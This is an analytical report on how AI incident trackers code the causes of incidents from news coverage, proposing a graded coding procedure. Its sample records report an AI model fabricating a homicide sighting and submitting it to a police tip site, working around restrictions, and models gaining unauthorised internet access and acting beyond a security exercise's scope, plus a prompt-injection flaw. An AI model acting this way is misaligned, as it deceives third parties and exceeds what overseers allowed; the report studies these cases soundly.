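From 2021 to 2025, the shares of incidents classified as intentional and as human-caused rose, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

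The unintentional share of incidents can fall even when AI systems fail just as often. If one year has 60 unintentional and 40 intentional incidents and the next has 60 unintentional and 100 intentional ones, the unintentional share falls from 60% to 37.5%, although just as many systems have failed.

Some of the growth in intentional incidents is probably real, because tools for making convincing fakes became widely available in these years. But *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) warns that the press may overreport sensational and easily understood subjects such as deepfake impersonations. Problems in how companies design and test models may go underreported, partly because companies have little incentive to publish them. The paper found malicious use in 198 of 499 incidents, but failures related to the release of a system, such as poor information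 about its limits, in only nine.

Editors' searches, such as the one for manipulated media in Kosovo, can also change the mix of incidents recorded. Nobody has measured how much such coverage and searches raise the overall share coded as intentional.

Most codes for deepfake scams are probably right, since someone who clones a voice to steal money acts on purpose. Any distortion in the trend is therefore more likely to come from selection bias than attribution bias, and recoding the incidents would not remove it. Estimates of exposure would help, but they are especially hard to make for intentional harms. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either trend, because attackers do not disclose what they are doing and failed attacks often go unreported.

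Changes in the coding method could also produce trends. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classed 35% of incidents as high risk under the EU AI Act and 3% as unacceptable, compared with 26% and 5% now. New incidents may explain the difference, but researchers also rewrote the instructions for this field during their 2026 pilot study. If the tracker adopted the new instructions, part of the change comes from the coding. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tracker's patterns as indicative and asks users to validate them through further analysis.

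### From records to reports and taxonomies

Many publications use the records in ways that wrong cause codes barely affect. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for example, takes the AIID's size from the MIT tracker and reproduces a chart of reports per year. Others use the records to assess risk. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) cites work that drew on the AIID for ethical risk assessments in healthcare, cybersecurity and automated hiring. Mylius, who developed the MIT tracker's software, warned in Booth's article for TIME that the database lumps very different technologies together, which makes trends hard to see.

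Li and colleagues coded incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and found that problems in how people use generative AI were far more common than problems in its design or development. They therefore call for more emphasis on non-technical measures, including public education and disclosure. If the press overreports deepfakes, these counts are a weaker reason to prioritize such measures, though the measures might still be worthwhile.

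The researchers recorded every failure that applied, unlike coders who use the MIT entity field. When lawyers filed court documents with invented citations, the researchers coded both the model's fabrication and the lawyers' failure to check the citations.

### What child-related incidents imply for evaluations

Developers usually evaluate a model before release with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and with testers who try to provoke harmful answers. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used incident records to argue that such evaluations miss much of the harm to children. They coded 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from AIM, and assigned each a single primary failure, defined as the failure most directly implicated in the harm.

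| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment failure | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Failure in privacy or data handling | 59 | 4% |

They conclude that evaluations of the model alone are necessary but cannot anticipate the kinds of harm that appear most often in the records.

Two coders agreed only moderately on the primary failure in a sample of 150 incidents. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.67. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional. The totals in the table may be more reliable than the alpha suggests. The coders disagreed most about whether an incident broke social norms or official rules, and about whether a use was improper or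 malicious. Both codes in each pair belong to the same row of the table, so confusing them would not change the totals.

Coders may also disagree about which row some incidents belong in. For example, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers treat this as a violation of contextual norms, which counts as a deployment failure, but another coder might blame the model that wrote the replies. Of the 398 incidents with that code, at least 292 would have to move to the model row before model failures became the largest group, so the ranking would hold even if coders disagreed about many of them.

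Coding only one failure per incident is a bigger problem for the conclusion about evaluations. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a technical failure, although they attribute its severity to the school's procedure, which had no human check before the armed response. Similarly, an incident coded as a deployment failure could also involve a model fault that testers might have caught. The 15% in the table is therefore not the share of incidents that better model evaluations could have prevented. Estimating that share would require coding every contributing factor.

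The primary failure also doesn't reliably indicate the remedy. Malicious use was the primary failure in 100 of 447 incidents of sexualization or sexual exploitation, so Jiao and colleagues infer that controls on misuse alone would miss most such cases. But an incident with a different primary code may still involve a malicious user. And when students in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nude pictures of classmates, the researchers coded the incident as malicious use but recommended restricting what image tools will generate.

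The paper's best argument about evaluations comes from a single case and does not depend on the counts. A 14-year-old formed an attachment to a chatbot character over several months and then died by suicide. Such a relationship can be harmful even if no single reply breaks a rule, so a test that grades replies one at a time could miss the danger. We can't tell from the codes how many of the other incidents work this way.

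### Documented and inferred distortion

Researchers documented the inflated self-harm counts and the low precision of some OWASP categories by rechecking the records. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports a similar check of language models that summarise news articles. One model extracted statements about how organisations responded to incidents from 100 articles, and another compared 375 of these statements with the articles. It judged 86.7% to be faithful. Most of the others had dropped the article's hedging or attribution, so a sentence such as "the company said it had removed the videos" could become "the company removed the videos". The check didn't cover claims about causes, but a model that drops "allegedly" from claims about responses may well drop it from those too.

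News stories about the same incident can also explain it differently. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how well AIM and the AIID inform policy on work. One incident involved an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked female applicants lower. Some articles blamed sexist training data, while others presented the algorithm as better than human judgment. A coder could reasonably infer different causes from these articles, but Ledford did not test whether any coder did.

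News coverage also affected which workers stood out in the records. AIM incidents about workers tended to cluster in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage. AIM listed workers as affected in 70% of that sector's incidents about future threats. A policymaker who ranked industries by these records might put actors ahead of warehouse staff because more journalists had written about actors.

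It is still an inference that wrong cause codes have reversed a real priority. The error rates of 40% and 10% in the worked example are invented, because nobody has compared a large set of news-based codes with the results of investigations. The AIID's site shows 699 MIT entity codes for "AI" and 281 for "human", so a net 210 incidents, or 30% of those coded "AI", would have to move to "human" before humans became the more common cause. The Tempe crash would be one of them if the coder followed the NTSB's probable cause. Until more codes are compared with investigations, no one can say whether the true figure is nearer 3% or 30%.

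### Records of who is held responsible

Richards and colleagues accept that news stories contain too little technical detail to teach developers how to avoid most failures, but they argue that the records are valuable for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to harm. In such studies, a journalist's choice of whom to blame is part of the evidence.

In an analysis of 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 reports, being identifiable did not make companies more likely to respond. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response. Four-fifths of these unattributed incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came mostly from victims, schools and legislators.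 For example, after students at a New Jersey high school allegedly circulated fake nude pictures of classmates, parents organised meetings and state politicians promised new laws.

Only five of the 163 reports that editors tagged as responses were official statements that met the AIID's definition. More often, the reports contained a quote obtained by a journalist, and many of the quotes shifted the blame. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it. Coverage of Tesla crashes shows that blame can also shift towards a company. Earlier research on self-driving cars found that people usually blame the driver, but after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists asked why the company could sell an unfinished system.

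This is a good defence of the records as evidence about accountability, though selection bias still limits it. The sample of responses is small, and a missing response may mean only that nobody submitted the article that reported it. Richards and colleagues heard from one frequent contributor who stopped looking for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

The defence also suggests a use for the MIT entity codes. They follow what a source presents as the main cause, so the 699 "AI" codes could be a rough measure of how often published accounts present AI that way.

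## Coding causes more reliably from biased sources

Most AI incidents will never get an official investigation, so trackers will keep coding causes from news stories, lawsuits and company statements. They can do this more reliably if coders record who made each causal claim, what evidence supports it and how confident they are in it.

### A seven-step procedure

The procedure below combines existing practices with proposals, several of them adapted from drug safety and aviation.

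| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Trace each article to its original source and count copies once | Partly in use: Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to avoid derivative rewrites and redundant syndicated copies, but the OECD lists no such step for AIM |
| 2. List each causal claim with its author, date and evidence | Proposal: GMF coders come closest, because they attach the passage that supports each label |
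| 3. Look for the strongest contrary account | Partly in use: the AIID's guide recommends looking for contrary reporting as a check on editors' prior beliefs |
| 4. Code several contributing factors, each with a confidence grade | Partly in use: GMF coders do this, but only for technical failures |
| 5. Allow "cannot be determined" | Mostly a proposal: CSET coders can answer "maybe", but only about whether AI is linked to the harm |
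| 6. Have a second coder work without headlines or outlet names | Proposal: CSET had two people code each incident independently, which is half of this step |
| 7. Reopen the record when findings appear | Partly in use: AIID editors revise records when later reporting undermines them, but their audits concentrate on names, dates and titles, not causes |

An agency byline or a run of identical sentences usually means that an article was copied. Rewrites are harder to recognise, so the coder has to trace each "according to" back to someone who saw the event, holds a document or spoke to a witness. Two articles support each other only if their reporters obtained the causal claim independently.

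In the third step, the strongest account is the one with the best evidence, and it may come from a small outlet. A coder who has only the "rogue chatbot" story in the pharmacy case would look for evidence about the chain's settings and might find the trade journal article. If a reasonable search finds nothing, the coder should note that.

For the fourth and fifth steps, a tracker could simplify the WHO-UMC categories into four grades:

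- "Established" means that two parties with separate evidence agree, or that outsiders can check a document or log.
- "Probable" means that one party with access to the evidence reports the factor and no credible account contradicts it.
- "Possible" means that the factor fits the facts, but so does another explanation.
- "Cannot be determined" means that the deciding evidence is missing or contradictory.

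A claim that benefits only the party making it should be coded no higher than "possible" until someone else supports it. Otherwise, a company could get its own excuse coded as "probable" just because no one else has the logs.

The second coder should still know whether a claim comes from a developer, a victim or the police, because the source's interests could bias it. Hiding headlines and outlet names removes only part of the news framing, because loaded words remain in the text and a coder may recognise a famous case anyway. Nobody has shown that headlines change cause codes, so hiding these details is a precaution that takes little effort.

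### A sample record: the false murder tip

Late on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented sighting through a Philadelphia police website for tips on unsolved homicides. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News (2026), and published an account two days later.

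Four of twelve articles that appeared between October 9 and 14 ran the same Associated Press story, so they count as one source (Fortune, 2026; Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026; WPXI, 2026; Police1, 2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cited a local station's report by way of The Verge and said nobody knew which model was involved, although Anthropic had named it the day before.

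The twelve articles appear to rest on two original accounts, one from Anthropic and one from the police. These are only partly independent, because the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and only then found it in their own records. The police can confirm that the tip arrived and what happened to it, but only Anthropic can say what the model was doing at the time.

The claims below come from Anthropic's report, as Bot Mutiny (2026) and Fortune quote it, and from the police statement.

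| Causal claim | Author and date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submitted the tip while inventing and performing tasks on random web pages | Anthropic, October 9 | Anthropic's logs, and the tip in police records |
| Claude's instructions ruled out submitting "anything destructive" but did not rule out forms | Anthropic, October 9 | Anthropic's description of the instructions |
| In most of the cases in the report, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping | Anthropic, October 9 | Anthropic's reading of its logs |
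| The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it | Police, October 9 | Police records |
| Anthropic took unacceptably long to detect and report the tip | Police, October 9 | The dates of the tip and of Anthropic's notice |

Anthropic calls the behaviour in the third claim "persistence". It applied the term to most of its cases, not to each one, but a reader of the AP story could easily take it as the explanation for the Philadelphia tip. Persistence fits that case poorly, because the instructions had not restricted forms and there was no obvious obstacle to work around.

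The last claim is an important criticism, though it concerns the delay and not the cause of the tip. The AP story as Fortune published it leaves out the word "unacceptable". A coder who counted the four copies as four sources might conclude that the police had mostly made a general appeal to technology companies.

The coded record might look like this:

| Contributing factor | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
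| Claude invented a sighting and submitted it | Established | Anthropic admits it, and the police found the tip |
| Anthropic ran the test on live websites | Established | The tip reached a real police site |
| The instructions allowed Claude to submit forms | Probable | Only Anthropic has described the instructions, but nobody contradicts it |
| Anthropic had no effective check on what Claude submitted | Probable | The tip went through, and Anthropic found it 72 days later |
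| Claude tends to work around restrictions | Possible | Anthropic reports this for most of its cases, but it may not apply here |
| Why Claude invented a witness instead of choosing a harmless task | Cannot be determined | The public has neither the full instructions nor the model's reasoning |

The third factor partly excuses the model, which did not break an explicit rule against forms, but it counts against the people who wrote the instructions. The claim does not simply serve Anthropic's interest, so "probable" is reasonable.

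The tip probably counts as an incident under the AIID's rule for near harm. Atherton and McGregor require that something independent of the AI system prevented the harm, not one of the system's built-in safeguards, and the spam filter belonged to the police site. If detectives had received the tip, they might have wasted time looking for a witness who did not exist.

Under the MIT scheme, the coder would have to choose between "AI" for Claude and "human" for the people who designed the test. The timing field would also be hard to code, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale but Anthropic was using it in an internal test. The record above avoids the choice between "AI" and "human" and shows which facts a later investigation could change. Its review date should come soon after any independent examination of the logs.

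### A developer's account is also a frame

Anthropic's account of the tip is the most detailed because the company had the logs, but it also chose what to include and how to describe it. Entman's four functions all appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) or in press quotations from it. Anthropic defines the problem as "unintended" behaviour in testing and attributes it to persistence and a gap in the instructions. It evaluates the cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". Its remedies are changes to training and monitoring, and a suspension of live internet access for internal evaluations.

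The police described the same event differently. They saw the problem as false information in a murder case with "real victims, grieving families", and they wanted technology companies to prevent such submissions. Both accounts are consistent with the known facts.

Headline writers added frames of their own:

| Source | Headline wording | Cause it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkewicz (2026), Fox Business | Claude "fabricates eyewitness account" | A dishonest model |
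| O'Mara (2026), Fox 29 | "Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip" | A badly run test |
| Novaknown | Claude "was told not to submit anything destructive" | A disobedient model |

Novaknown's headline describes the instruction accurately but omits that the instructions allowed forms. A coder who read only that headline could record disobedience, though the evidence for it is weak.

Machine-written records can also repeat a developer's framing. The OECD's AIM entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) states that Anthropic's researchers "discovered" emotion-like states that influenced a model's behaviour. "Reported" would have shown that the finding was the company's own.

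A developer can also change its explanation as it examines more evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios (2026), the company attributed the access to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) still attributed the connection to a misconfiguration, but now also called the models' actions "misaligned". Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. The incident count rose from three to four because the first search had missed some transcripts.

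A coder working in July could reasonably have recorded only a human mistake, but the September evidence supports two contributing factors. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* nevertheless said that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is a fair description of how the models reached the internet, but it does not explain what they did there.

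In a similar case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, so a misconfiguration cannot explain the incident. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report on the case. A coder can therefore compare accounts from two parties with different interests, which is impossible for most incidents.

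### Auditing a whole database

Three tests would help a tracker find out how often its existing codes are wrong, which careful coding of individual records will not reveal. The tracker could run all three without recoding every incident.

Researchers could first repeat the comparison made for the Tempe crash on a random sample of incidents for which a court, an investigator or released logs have established the main facts. Experts would code that evidence without seeing the tracker's codes, then compare their codes with the tracker's. If the error rate is around 20%, about 60 incidents would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points, and about 250 to within five. The researchers could then use the error rates to correct the tracker's totals.

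This method is limited because investigated incidents are not typical. Officials investigate fatal crashes much more often than voice-cloning scams, so an error rate for crashes may be a poor estimate of the rate for scams. Researchers should report a separate rate for each type of incident and note which types have too few investigations to estimate one.

The second is the rewording test proposed earlier for language models and human coders. Suppose a tracker's coder classifies a sensational and a neutral version of each of 100 incidents, and the two codes match for 85. For 12 of the others, the coder chooses "AI" only for the sensational version, and for three, only for the neutral one. A coder who was merely inconsistent would switch codes about equally often in each direction, and would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3.5% of the time. The sensational wording therefore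 probably raised the share of "AI" codes, by about nine percentage points.

Other versions could repeat the framing of a developer, a plaintiff's lawyer or a partisan outlet. This test doesn't require an official investigation, but it would not detect a coder who makes the same mistake on every version.

The third test is to recompute published results without disputed records, such as those on which coders disagree or whose main factor is only "possible". For example, 699 (71%) of the AIID's 988 incidents with MIT codes have the entity code "AI". Suppose 200 of the 988 are in dispute, 150 coded "AI" and 50 coded "human".

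| Treatment of the 200 disputed records | Share coded "AI" |
|---|---|
| Keep the current codes | 71% |
| Leave them out | 70% |
| Count them all as "human" | 56% |
| Count them all as "AI" | 76% |

Leaving out the disputed records barely changes the result, which could be falsely reassuring. The last two rows show how wrong the published share could be if the disputed codes all erred in the same direction. In this example, "AI" would remain the most common code in every case, but an analyst could not claim that its share was close to 71%.

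### Evidence from logs and system records

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that news-based databases lack, and each would help with the Philadelphia tip:

- **Activity logs** cover everything that goes into and comes out of a system, including its instructions, the web pages it read and its written reasoning. They could show whether Claude treated the tip form as a real one.
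- **System details** include the exact model version, its settings and a history of recent changes. Investigators need them to rerun the task and see how often the model invents a witness.
- **Tool information** covers what the system could do with a browser or an account, and any errors it met. It could show whether anything blocked Claude before it submitted the form.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include information that is not sensitive, such as the model version and redacted logs. Companies would keep the rest and share it with investigators who ask for it. In serious cases, investigators might also need secure access to the model itself.

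EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data with a malicious email, shows why causes are hard to code from public notices. The notices describe the attack but not why the software followed the hidden instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from a user's request, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. The two explanations require different fixes, and an outside coder cannot tell which is correct.

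Logs also have limits. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and companies may delete logs before anyone needs them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days because the tip came from its own test. Under the 30-day default, a customer's conversation from the same night would have been deleted by then.

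Someone also has to notice an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. News stories and complaints will therefore remain useful for finding incidents even if companies keep perfect logs.

### Legal reporting duties

Laws now require some companies to report incidents, and each law uses a different causal test. The EU and California deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues. The crash rules are the June 2025 amended version from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

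| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with at least a reasonably likely link to a high-risk AI system | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving one of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials |
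| NHTSA crash reporting | Certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of impact | 5 days for the most serious, monthly for some others | The public, with some details removed |

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider therefore cannot wait for proof, although the Act does not say how likely a link must be. For a death, suspicion of a causal link is enough. The deadlines in the table are the maximum time allowed.

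If the pharmacy assistant counted as a high-risk system and the man's bleeding as serious harm, the provider would probably have to report the incident. The bleeding followed the assistant's wrong answer, and a link between them is not unlikely just because the blood thinner alone could have caused the bleeding. The Act also covers incidents that a system indirectly leads to, so the provider would still have to report even though the man himself decided to take the drug.

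Article 73 also helps preserve evidence. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The Act originally set Article 73 to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, postponing those rules also delays most of the reports. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later.

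SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition, which New York has also adopted, covers injuries or deaths from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Philadelphia tip fits none of these categories, because nobody was hurt and Claude misled the police rather than its developer, Anthropic. It would not be a serious incident under the EU definition either, unless it infringed someone's fundamental rights. Without Anthropic's voluntary disclosure, the public might never have learned of it.

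California's reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, although officials must publish anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027. Incident trackers will therefore get little new material soon from either the EU or the California reporting requirement.

NHTSA's crash data are more useful for coding causes because they are public and companies must report qualifying crashes regardless of cause. A company has to file a report even if it is sure that another driver was at fault. This gives companies one less way to filter out cases, but it also means that a crash report is not evidence that the automated system caused the crash. Companies also write the descriptions themselves, several may report the same crash, and the totals do not show how far the vehicles drove.

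### Cost, delay and who holds the evidence

The full procedure would be expensive for a nonprofit. If two coders each needed three hours per incident, 148 new records in three months would take about 300 hours of work a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. A tracker could reserve the full procedure for severe incidents and a random sample of the rest. Tracing copies and allowing "cannot be determined" add little work and could apply to every record.

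Delay is a weaker objection, because an editor can publish the event at once with a provisional cause and a review date. Evidence can even be lost during the wait if a company deletes its logs after 30 days. But someone has to be responsible for meeting the review date, and analysts should exclude provisional codes from cause statistics or count them separately.

The most serious objection to strict standards of proof is that they favour the companies that hold the evidence. If coders may not blame a model without its logs, a company can keep its product out of the statistics by withholding them. The procedure could also penalise companies for disclosing incidents. Anthropic's disclosure produced a record in which Claude's role is "established", whereas a company that deleted its logs might have received "cannot be determined" for the same behaviour.

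Coders can limit this problem by judging claims from victims and other outsiders on their evidence, without requiring technical proof. In the pharmacy case, a saved copy of the chat would show that the assistant gave the wrong answer, regardless of what the software firm released. Coders should also note who holds the missing evidence, whether anyone asked for it and how the company responded. A table of causes could then have a separate column for cases that remain undetermined because a company refused to share its records.

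Coders should not treat a company's refusal to share logs as proof of fault. Ezell and colleagues point out that privacy law, confidentiality agreements and uncertainty about liability can all prevent sharing. They also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse the logs they receive, and that the public may never learn the results. Among other measures, they suggest releasing part of the data from private investigations. Even a short official statement of the contributing factors would let incident trackers record findings instead of guesses.
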